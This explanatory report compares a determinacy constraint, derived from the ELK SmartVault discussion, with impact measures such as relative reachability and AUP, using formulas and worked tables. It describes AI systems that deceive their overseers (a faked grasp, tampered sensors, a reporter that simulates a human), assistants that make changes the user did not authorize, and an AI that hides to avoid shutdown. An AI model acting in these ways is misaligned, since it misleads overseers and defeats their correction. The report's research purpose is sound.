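# Keeping Human Concepts Determinate and Limiting an AI's Impact: A Comparison of Two Safety Constraints

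## What problem are the two constraints meant to solve?

Some AI systems act by planning. They consider many possible courses of action, predict the result of each, and carry out the one whose predicted result scores best. People can supervise such a system as long as they can follow its plans. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about plans becoming too long or too strange for anyone to check.

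Two of their ideas for that situation restrict what the planner may do to the world. An impact measure is a penalty that grows with the difference between the world an AI brings about and some baseline, such as the world if the AI had done nothing. A determinacy constraint requires the AI to choose plans under which certain ordinary human questions ("is she alive?", "is the diamond still in the room?") still have definite answers. Researchers have published formulas for impact measures and experiments on them. The determinacy idea comes mostly from passing remarks in a 2021 report about a related problem, and this report names it only for convenience.

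### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates that neighbouring problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which houses a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot work out how to operate it against a clever thief, so an AI operates it. The owner can only watch the room through a camera.

This AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People say whether they like the predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then tries different action sequences to find one whose predicted footage people should like. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions themselves,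 so the search can find defences that no human guard would have thought of.

It also makes the design unsafe. One action sequence keeps the diamond on its pedestal, while another lets a thief swap it for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the footage is the same, the plans get the same verdict, and nothing in the search favors the one that protects the diamond. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any number of sensors, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. They also don't think people can simply decline to build such systems, because if searching over incomprehensible plans works very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to do it.

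Small versions of this have happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned from people comparing pairs of video clips. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. A commenter on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on the wiki Arbital, passes on a similar story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, about a robot that positioned a block so that it appeared on its cameras to be in a slot when it was nowhere near. Both problems were easy to fix, the first with visual cues for depth and the second, as far as the commenter remembered, with data on the robot's joints. But they were easy to fix because people could see what had gone wrong, which they can't do in the SmartVault.

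*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a Diamond object in it, and some lines of code act as a protector and others as a robber. Three checks then report how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, while the protector's code has rewritten the other two checks to return the values a diamond would give, whatever is in the list. All three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. We still know that the diamond isn't safe, because the benchmark defines it as safe exactly when a Diamond object remains in the list. Nobody can settle the question by definition for a real diamond, and the determinacy constraint starts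 from this difference.

### Asking the model

The predictor's accuracy suggests a solution. To forecast correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the swap, the predictor must have taken the swap into account somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" about the swap. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

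Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's factual questions about it. As *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* describes the scheme, the machine answers questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and people decide for themselves whether to go ahead with a plan.

The natural way to train a reporter is on easy cases. Let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, have people label what happened, and hope that the reporter stays accurate when the plans get harder. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would pass this training:

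- The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

On the easy cases, a person watching believes the truth, so the translator and the simulator give identical answers. They differ only on a plan that would fool the person, where the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. The simulator therefore leaves the owner with the original problem of a search that rewards deception. If the people labelling the training cases make a few mistakes, the simulator even scores better than the translator, since it reproduces the mistakes.

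It is hard to penalize the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer about a real diamond and a well-faked one. But a simulator can get around this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more generally, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. Good answers in training therefore don't prove that the reporter is a translator, though such training may still produce one. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the inside of the model.

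### When the categories do not line up

Friedl and colleagues assume that each question asks for the value of a variable in a causal model of the environment. Christiano and colleagues think much of the difficulty lies in that assumption. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. When the two models' categories do not match, alignment researchers call this an ontology mismatch.

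In the diamond example, a person keeps track of the diamond with a few coarse options: in the vault, in a robber's pack, out of the country. The predictor might instead record what is at every point in space, with nothing that corresponds to "the diamond's location". The reporter can still translate fairly easily by searching the points for the diamond and then checking which human option covers that spot. But if the predictor works with molecules, atoms, or fields, each further layer makes the translation rule longer. The rule for imitating a human viewer stays the same length, so at some stage imitation becomes simpler for training to find. In the worst case, the most accurate model has no part that corresponds to "diamond".

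Christiano and colleagues treat the physics version as a useful picture but doubt that it will occur; they worry more about messy mismatches that no one could describe so cleanly. Some evidence is encouraging. *Natural Latents* (2025), a mathematical paper on when two agents with different world models can translate each other's concepts, points out that today's neural networks seem to contain much structure that people can interpret, and that separately trained networks tend towards similar internal representations. But Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, detected cases in language and vision models where a concept missing from a list of human concepts creates relations among the listed concepts that the list cannot accommodate. The overlap between human and AI concepts therefore looks large but incomplete, though all of this evidence concerns models of a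 world already familiar to people.

A powerful planner could change that world. Suppose the AI protects the diamond by taking it apart and storing the carbon atoms in a hundred sealed flasks around the vault, ready for reassembly on request. Even if the predictor gets the position of every atom right and the reporter translates perfectly, they can't give a yes or no answer to "Is the diamond in the room?", because the question was never made for this situation.

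### Side effects

Impact measures grew out of a humbler worry, about systems that do what they were asked and damage something else along the way. Ask an office assistant program to cancel one meeting, and it may cancel that meeting and then the whole recurring series. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted mishaps of this kind in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, which 11 language models each attempted. In 15.2% of the runs the model made a change, or sent a message, that the user had not authorized. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal the figure was 12.8%, and a test of task success alone would have passed every one of those. Many of the violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the right move was to ask a question first and any change at all counted against the model. Leaving those requests out, 4.1% of the successful runs still overstepped. (The benchmark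 records whether a change was authorized, without judging how much harm it did.)

Most research on side effects uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example, a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in it. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot, box and vase are and whether the vase is in one piece. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as rolling forward a little. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action for every state the robot might be in. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to states, and training pushes the robot towards the policy that collects the most reward.

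If the robot gets reward only for delivering the box, and the quickest route runs through the vase, then the best policy breaks the vase. If anything, more training makes this worse. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term "negative side effects" to those that would remain even if the system found the ideal policy for its reward, which places the fault in the reward. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still break a lamp, hurt a cat, or cause some other harm they failed to think of.

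*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore proposes penalizing "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget for it. This might help because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary disturbance will probably make things worse. That argument is only about the average disturbance, and Lindner and colleagues point out that some side effects are neutral and some are good. With a strong enough planner, however, the bad ones could be very large. In an example from Arbital, an agent fills a cauldron with water using a self-replicating robot, which goes on to flood inhabited areas.

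### Two instructions that sound alike

Under the impact constraint, a planner favours, among the plans that do the job, those that leave the world close to the baseline. Turner and Multicore, in *Impact Regularization*, describe it informally as penalizing an AI for "affecting us too much".

The determinacy constraint has to be derived from the argument Christiano and colleagues give for limiting ELK to narrow questions, those that already mean something to people and whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what had happened. This could be a serious limitation, given how many strange situations a powerful AI might create, but they argue that questions about whether people are safe don't become borderline in a world that is going well. Once it is "ambiguous whether humans are alive, healthy, happy", something has already gone wrong. They offer this as a reason not to demand more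 of the reporter. The determinacy constraint turns it into an instruction to the planner to avoid plans that would make the chosen questions ambiguous, which rules out the plan with the flasks.

Keeping human concepts determinate protects very little on its own. The question "Is the diamond still in the room?" has a definite answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen. The constraint keeps the question answerable, but a reporter must then answer it truthfully, and people must reject the plan if they dislike the answer. An impact penalty doesn't require a reporter or anyone to look at the result.

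Arbital lists conservatism and low impact as separate research problems, but a reader could still easily take the two constraints for one idea, because both require the AI to leave the world recognizably as it was. An impact measure would presumably also penalize the flasks, along with most schemes exotic enough to unsettle the meaning of "alive" or "diamond". Christiano and colleagues suggest that, where possible, people should go on living under the kinds of conditions they are adapted to, which sounds much like a request for low impact, though they add that they do not mean whatever would have happened by default. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* also links the two constraints. It describes a planner that sticks to familiar means, such as making a burrito by cooking rather than with nanomachines, and presents this habit as a backstop in case a low-impact measure has a loophole.

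If a determinacy constraint is an impact penalty with a special list of things to leave alone, then what researchers have learned about impact penalties, including how they fail, applies to it too. If the two constraints are different, there should be concrete plans that one allows and the other forbids, and we need to identify them. We also need to know whether a determinacy constraint avoids two well-known problems with impact measures. Choosing a baseline is difficult, and an AI has an incentive to cancel its earlier effects, including useful ones, to reduce the measured difference.

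## What does it mean to keep human questions determinate?

Christiano and colleagues defend narrow questions because they want to use them instead of asking an AI how good some distant future would be. Answering that properly might take concepts that nobody has yet, for example to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. In the scheme they sketch, each person judges only the next day or so of their own life. Suppose the AI can lock the door tonight or leave it unlocked. The owner asks it factual questions about both versions of tomorrow, learns that she misses a meal in one of them, and picks the version of herself she would rather trust with the decisions that follow. That future self chooses a successor in the same way, and so on down a long chain. Christiano and colleagues hope that people late in the chain will have grown wise enough to answer the hard questions. In the meantime,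 the AI's job is to keep everyone safe and their options open.

This scheme needs only very simple facts, such as whether she ate, whether anyone hurt her, and whether the person at the end of the day is still her. But those facts have to exist at every link. If it is unclear whether the person at the next link is alive, or is the same person, she has nobody definite to hand over to.

### The argument from a good future

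Christiano and colleagues let the AI be wrong in unclear cases because they think nobody's life or health is in doubt in a future that is going well, so any such doubt means that something has already gone wrong. That claim already has exceptions. A patient whose brain has stopped for good while a ventilator keeps her heart beating is a borderline case of being alive, but having such patients in hospitals doesn't mean the world has gone wrong. Some people may also one day choose to change themselves so much that it's unclear whether they are still alive. The scheme leaves that choice to later and wiser people. So the claim works better as an interim rule that the AI shouldn't put people into such a condition before they have had time to think about it.

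The argument has a more serious gap just before its conclusion. Suppose the search turns up a plan that would leave people in a state where it is unclear whether they are alive, and the reporter, which is allowed to be wrong in unclear cases, answers "yes, alive". The owner then approves the plan. Something has gone wrong, as the argument predicts, but nobody found out in time to stop it. Wrong answers in unclear cases are harmless only if the planner has some other reason to avoid those cases.

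### Letting the reporter answer "ambiguous"

A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification*, a write-up that responds to Christiano and colleagues, gives such a reason. The write-up considers a hypothetical procedure for training reporters. It guarantees that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it answers "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones that people could label themselves. People could then add that new case to the training data and run the procedure again. Repeating this without end would turn a small set of easy examples into a reporter that answers everything, including questions whose answers seem to depend on what people value. The write-up treats this as a sign that the procedure may be impossible, though it does not derive a contradiction.

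All of this assumes that every case has a true yes-or-no answer, an assumption the commenter considers unnecessary. If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, we can leave open whether the diamond was safe. The reporter only needs to recognize the easy cases, get some of the hard but clear ones right, and answer "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner that wants a plan for which the answer is "yes, the diamond is safe" will then pass over the ambiguous plans. In the commenter's other example, we want to be sure that no one is burning in a volcano. The planner can steer towards a future where that is clear, without deciding for every possible arrangement of molecules whether it is a person.

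This is very nearly the determinacy constraint, except that it requires a clear "yes" and the constraint requires only a clear answer. It also closes the gap in the argument if the reporter can tell where the clear cases end. In another reply in the same discussion, a commenter doubts that the reporter could tell this without knowing a good deal about human values, and gives the example of a pet dog turned into its mirror image. The person they were answering thought that a system could at least extend its examples to whatever follows from them logically, and stop there. That would be safe, but it might not cover many of the hard cases.

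The nearest thing to a statement of the constraint as a goal comes from Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. Xu expects that the world might become strange much faster than people can understand it. In that case, Xu wants to use narrow questions, which have clear answers, to push AIs into giving people "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate".

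The word "locally" makes this a much smaller requirement than keeping the whole world familiar. Another reply in that thread describes a world with a normal room and a crazy room, where questions about the normal room are easy and questions about the crazy room are hard. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that people cannot even ask about, and they don't mind if the AI describes those events as chance. On this view, an AI could run factories on principles nobody understands, as long as the people living nearby could still get clear answers about themselves.

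Xu also describes a narrow question as one that every state of the world settles, and suggests treating this as an empirical claim about diamonds. The claim is false if it covers every possible state, since the diamond stored as carbon in a hundred flasks is a counterexample. But it might be true of every state that an AI is likely to bring about, in which case the constraint would be unnecessary. How much the constraint matters therefore depends on how easily human concepts become indeterminate.

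### Why concepts run out

Philosophers examined this long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann considers the statement that there is a cat next door. You can check this by going to look, stroking the animal and hearing it purr. But if it then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, our use of the word "cat" would not settle whether it was still a cat or something new, because nobody had such an animal in mind.

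Waismann called this feature of concepts *open texture* and distinguished it from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about how many grains make one, and a rule setting the number would fix that. Even a seemingly precise term like "gold" has open texture. Waismann imagines a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. We could make a rule for that case too, but there would always be others we had not foreseen. Anyone who defines "alive" for a planner has the same problem, and the planner may itself create the unforeseen cases.

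Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) adds, in section 142, that our words depend on how things usually go. Their use is clear in normal cases, and the more abnormal the case, the less we know what to say. A shopkeeper prices a lump of cheese by weighing it. If lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, this procedure would lose its point. Each lump would still weigh something at each moment, but "the weight of this lump" would no longer give the shopkeeper a basis for a price. So an AI could make a question indeterminate without changing the thing it is about, by making odd events common.

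Personal survival is the most important case here. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a range of operations, from one that replaces a few of a patient's cells to one that replaces everything, so that the person who wakes up has the body and mind of Greta Garbo. The patient survives the mildest operation but not the most drastic. Parfit found it hard to believe that a few cells could make the difference between life and death, and concluded that in the middle of the range "will I survive?" has no answer, even for someone who knows every other fact about the operation. Christiano and colleagues' own test is what the answer would be to someone who understood what had happened, and by that test the question is no longer narrow in the middle of the range.

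However, Parfit's view only partly supports the constraint. He held that what matters in survival is how much of the patient's memory, character and intentions carries on, rather than identity. How much carries on has a definite answer even in the middle of the range, so a missing answer to "is it still her?" would be no loss in itself. The constraint can still be useful on this view as a warning, because a plan that would make it unclear whether someone survived usually involves a drastic change to them, and the people affected may want to know before it is carried out.

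### A definition

The determinacy constraint has no published formal definition, so this report constructs one from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine set out in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). An *admissible sharpening* is a way of making a vague word precise without misusing it. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

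Let *Q* be the set of yes-or-no questions that the designers choose to protect. Let *w* be a possible world, meaning a complete course of events up to some date, with its past included. Each question *q* in *Q* has a set *S*(*q*) of admissible sharpenings, and each sharpening *s* gives an answer *s*(*w*), yes or no, in every world. Then:

- *q* is determinate in *w* if *s*(*w*) is the same for every *s* in *S*(*q*).
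- *D* is the set of worlds in which every question in *Q* is determinate.
- The planner may choose a plan only if *P*(*w* is outside *D*, given the plan) ≤ *ε*, where *P* is the probability according to the predictor and *ε* is a small limit.

The planner uses its previous score to choose among the plans that pass. To apply the rule, it needs to know which predicted worlds lie in *D*, which already requires a trustworthy reporter.

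This is the absolute version of the constraint, which depends only on whether the questions are determinate in the resulting world. A relative version would penalize only a loss of determinacy compared with what would otherwise have happened.

The limit can't be zero, because anyone may have a stroke tomorrow and end up on a ventilator whatever the AI does. It also has to depend on how many questions are on the list. If each of 1,000 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its answer, the chance that at least one does can be as high as one in a thousand.

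For example, the question "is she alive?" could be sharpened in these three ways. On the first, she is alive if her body still breathes and circulates blood, with or without a machine. On the second, she is alive if her brain works. On the third, she is alive if something carries on her memories and character.

| Case | Body | Brain | Memories and character | Is the question determinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
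| She is asleep at home | yes | yes | yes | Yes, she is alive |
| She died in a fire last year | no | no | no | Yes, she is dead |
| Her brain has stopped for good, and a ventilator keeps her heart beating | yes | no | no | No |
| A scanner destroyed her body while copying her brain, and a program now talks and remembers as she did | no | no | yes | No |

A plan that is likely to end with the scanned woman therefore fails. But this result depends on which sharpenings count as admissible. The law in many countries treats the woman on the ventilator as dead, so a designer who follows the law rules out the sharpening about the body and gets a definite "no" for her. If the designer also rules out memories and character, the scanned woman is definitely dead too. Designers can't make these choices from physics alone. They have to look at how people use the word and what people care about when they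 use it, so the definition of *D* depends on some knowledge of human values even though the questions themselves are factual.

The wording of the questions also matters. Fine requires sharpenings to respect the links between words, so no sharpening makes the same person both alive and dead. The question "is she either alive or dead?" therefore gets a "yes" on every sharpening, even for the woman on the ventilator, so a designer who put it on the list would protect nothing.

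In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson defends a rival theory of vagueness, on which even words like "heap" have exact boundaries that we cannot know. If he is right, each question has only one correct sharpening, so every question is determinate in every world and *D* excludes nothing. A defender of the constraint could reply by counting a boundary as admissible if, for all anyone can know, it might be the correct one. The table's entries would stay the same, but the last column would then show whether people could know the answer from the physical facts and the meaning of "alive".

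### Hidden answers and bad answers

A determinate question may have an answer that nobody can find. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake so good that no test available to the owner could expose it. The stone in the vault is still not the owner's diamond under any way of making "the diamond" more precise, so whether the diamond is in the vault has a definite answer, "no". In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Ramana Kumar objected to separating whether a question is determinate from whether anyone can find its answer. Kumar couldn't see in what sense a question was unambiguous if no set of observations could settle it for a person.

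The reply was that we can imagine toy universes simple enough to see exactly which features give rise to beliefs about diamonds, and then check whether those features are present. Christiano and colleagues' report describes such a universe, built on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Its imaginary inhabitants can see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. The objects they talk about correspond to exact patterns of cells, so there is a fact about whether a given object is at a given spot, even when the totals would be the same without it. That seems enough to answer Kumar. One participant in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* thought that ELK is mainly about cases of this kind, where it is clear what it would mean for the diamond to be there but people can't tell whether it is.

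The diamond in the flasks is the reverse case, in which the owner could know all the facts and still have no answer. But a definite answer can be terrible, and even human extinction can be well inside *D*. The constraint can also favor the worse option. If a plan might save a patient but leave her in a borderline state, while letting her die would leave no doubt, the constraint counts against trying to save her.

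Even people who hear every answer and can refuse a plan would miss some harms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world and picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Throughout those five years, she was clearly alive, healthy and the same person. The researchers hope to catch this kind of harm another way, by comparing her with the many versions of herself who saw other advertisements and didn't come to care about paperclips.

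### The strawberry made from scratch

Christiano and colleagues consider a borderline case in which an AI ordered to produce a strawberry on a plate makes one from scratch. They ask the reporter why the thing on the plate is the way it is. They don't expect it to answer "is that really a strawberry?", because it isn't clear which patterns of atoms count as strawberries.

An ordinary strawberry is the way it is because somebody picked it from a strawberry plant. It may be unclear whether its source was really a strawberry plant, since the AI might have made the plant from scratch too, with the right DNA. But we can ask the same question about that plant, which should have grown from the seed of an earlier plant, and keep asking until we reach a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. Nobody doubts what that plant was. For a strawberry made from scratch, this chain of questions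 breaks off at the first step. The AI may have no explanation that people could follow, and it is allowed to answer that something beyond their understanding happened. That answer is enough to show that nobody picked this strawberry from a plant in the ordinary way.

They treat people in the same way. What they want to know about a video of happy humans is whether the humans look well because the AI met their needs and they went on living normally, or for some other reason. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or at automata, or at actors trained to seem happy. Each of these breaks the normal course of causes, and the result looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it so. (The same goes for a chair that someone has secretly replaced with an identical one.)

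This is why the definition above uses whole courses of events rather than snapshots. Much also depends on which questions *Q* contains. If *Q* contains "is this a strawberry?", the plan to build one from atoms leads out of *D* and the constraint forbids it. If *Q* contains only "did this grow on a plant descended from the strawberry plants of 2021?", the answer is a definite "no", the plan stays inside *D*, and people decide whether they mind. Questions about history thus give many unclear cases a definite "no", so the constraint forbids fewer plans and more depends on the reporter.

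Some questions are poor candidates even when the world is normal. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and whose AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably agree that there was miasma, since people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should not agree. For most cases between these two, the theory of miasma is too crude to give an answer. Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as proof that a method for ELK had failed, and a designer should keep such questions off the list for the same reason.

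### What a search will find

Charlie Steiner raised the most damaging objection in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. A reply there had described "the diamond is sitting there and nothing weird happened to it" as a statement about something in the world. Steiner answered that whether it is the same diamond depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and that ignoring this will cause trouble once an optimizer has any reason to look for cases where the details of human thinking matter. Steiner did not object to finding a set of judgments that people are good at and working within it, but worried about assuming, until something goes wrong, that people are good at all the judgments of interest.

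Applied to *D*, the objection is about sharpenings that the designers forget. Suppose they overlook one, and that this misclassifies one in a million of the worlds that plans could produce. A plan chosen at random would almost never lead to one of those worlds, but a search through a billion plans will find about a thousand that do, and will choose one of them if it scores best. There is some reason to expect that one would, because a person stored as data can't catch flu or fall down the stairs. A planner told to keep people alive therefore does well by finding the loosest sense of "alive" that still passes.

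In a longer comment in the same discussion, a commenter argued that there is no single state of "knowing all the facts" against which to check an answer. A person can learn the facts in several ways, which may lead to different verdicts even in fairly ordinary cases. One of the report's authors replied that ELK requires only that an AI avoid unambiguously bad answers. If a person could reasonably agree with the AI after hearing the facts presented in some way, its answer probably isn't unambiguously bad. The author also asked for a concrete case in which people's judgments might differ and yet the wrong one would be catastrophic. The commenter took this to mean a case where people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, thought that such cases exist, and added that optimization might push an AI's plans towards them. Somebody else suggested that the problem is real but can wait, because present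 methods for ELK also fail in cases where it makes no difference how people learn the facts.

The advice to set unclear cases aside is sound for research on reporters. A method that gives a false answer about a plainly stolen diamond fails, and researchers can see that without settling what a diamond is. The advice helps a planner much less, because a planner chooses which cases come about and may bring about the unclear ones.

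The definition does offer designers a partial defence. Adding a sharpening to the list can never make *D* larger, because one more sharpening has to agree. Designers who are unsure whether some reading of "alive" is acceptable can include it. If they include a reading wrongly, the AI will turn down some acceptable plans, but if they omit one that mattered, it may carry out an unacceptable plan. This favours long lists, even though longer lists make the AI less useful and, if Waismann is right, no list will ever be complete.

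## How do impact measures work, and how well?

An impact measure is meant to spare designers the job of listing everything they care about. Lindner and colleagues put most of the published proposals into one formula:

*R*(*s*) = *R*₀(*s*) − *λ* · *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *s* is the state the AI has brought about, and *R*₀ is the reward its designers specified. The baseline *b* is the state to compare with *s*, and the deviation measure *d* gives the distance between the two as a number. The nonnegative factor *λ* (lambda) sets the penalty per unit of deviation.

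Penalizing side effects is more flexible than banning them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid it to break eggs, however much people wanted the omelette. With a penalty instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the loss of a vase in the agent's path.

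Designers usually choose one of three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the AI began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the AI had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action. Each baseline has its own problems, and designers can choose the deviation measure independently of the baseline.

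### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure adds up all differences from the baseline. But this treats pushing a crate across the floor the same as wedging it permanently into a corner, so researchers began measuring what the agent can still do instead of what has changed.

One option is to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of one state from another as *γ*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps on the quickest route and *γ* is a number such as 0.99. (If the world is partly random, they take the average under the best policy.) A baseline ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and the penalty is one minus that, or about 0.10. If there is no way back, the penalty is 1. The first irreversible action therefore brings the maximum penalty, and later damage adds nothing to it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues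 (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that an agent that has broken an egg can then set the kitchen on fire without any further penalty.

Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state, including those that have nothing to do with the baseline:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = the average, over all states *x*, of max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

For each state *x*, we work out how much harder *x* is to reach from the agent's current state than from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero. Breaking a second vase now adds to the penalty, because it makes more states unreachable.

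The penalty may be smaller than we'd expect, though. Suppose a room has ten vases, each whole or broken, and ignore everything else, including travel time. At the start the robot can reach all 1,024 combinations, since it can break any of the vases. Breaking one vase puts half of the combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. In the same way, making a two-egg omelette would leave a penalty of at most 0.25 for everything else that might go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

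Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact in terms of goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from the fact that designers can correct a faulty reward once they see what it leads to, but the correction is useless if the AI has already smashed the equipment it needs to pursue the new reward. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward will be. But an AI that stays able to pursue a varied set of goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, because damage such as spilling paint in a factory makes many goals harder at once.

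The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on did its best at that goal alone, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*₀(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

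Scale(*s*) can be the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). Without it, multiplying the auxiliary rewards by 1,000 would make the penalty 1,000 times larger, even though the goals would be the same.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to cover cases where people are about to switch the AI off. An AI that hides in the factory stays able to pursue its goals, which is a gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues see a drawback, because penalizing gains can also discourage the AI from making changes that people want.

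They show that both measures fit one pattern, the value-difference form:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = Σₓ *w*ₓ · *f*(*V*ₓ(*b*) − *V*ₓ(*s*))

Each *x* is a source of value, *V*ₓ is how much of that value the agent could get from a given state, *w*ₓ is a weight, and *f* turns the difference in *V*ₓ into a penalty. In relative reachability, each *x* is a state and *f* penalizes only losses. In AUP, each *x* is a goal and *f* penalizes any change, gain or loss, according to its size. Designers can also combine these choices, for example by using goals and penalizing only losses.

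In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues note that the current task is probably not the last thing people will want done, so they give the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state from which it could complete a randomly chosen future task. By itself, this bonus would encourage the agent to take food away from someone about to eat it, because a future task might involve the food. So they imagine a baseline agent that did nothing during the current task, and give the bonus only when both agents have reached the future goal. If the agent needs *n* steps to reach the goal and the baseline agent needs *n*′, the bonus depends on the larger number, so the agent gains nothing by doing better than the baseline. In a world without randomness, this future-tasks method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

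### A vase, two routes and three goals

In an example with invented numbers, the robot that has to carry a box past a vase earns 10 points for getting the box to the far side of the room and loses 1 point for each step. The straight route breaks the vase but takes only four steps, so it earns 6 points. The detour leaves the vase intact but takes six steps and earns 4 points, so without an impact penalty the robot takes the straight route.

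The designers choose three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in the vase, opening the window on the far side, and docking at the charger by the door. For each situation, the table gives a value from 0 to 1 for how well the robot could achieve each goal. In the baseline, the robot stays by the door. We compare against the baseline only once, at the end of the route.

| Auxiliary goal | Stay by the door | After the straight route | After the detour |
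|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open the window | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dock at the charger | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Average loss* | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| *Average change* | 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The average loss, as in relative reachability, counts only the values that fell. The average change, as in AUP, also counts values that rose, such as the window's. With the average change and *λ* = 10, the straight route scores 6 − 5.3 = 0.7, the detour scores 4 − 2.7 = 1.3, and staying put scores 0, so the robot takes the detour.

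The future-tasks version gives the same result as the average loss. For each goal, the reward is the smaller of the actual value and the baseline value. The average reward is 0.73 for staying put, 0.33 for the straight route and 0.60 for the detour, so the two routes fall short of staying put by 0.40 and 0.13.

If the designers forget about the flowers, the two remaining goals change by 0.4 on either route, so both routes get the same penalty. The robot then breaks the vase whenever it moves at all. The method therefore depends on at least one auxiliary goal becoming harder to achieve when something valuable breaks. The hope behind AUP is that almost any varied set of goals will include one like this.

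### Tests in gridworlds

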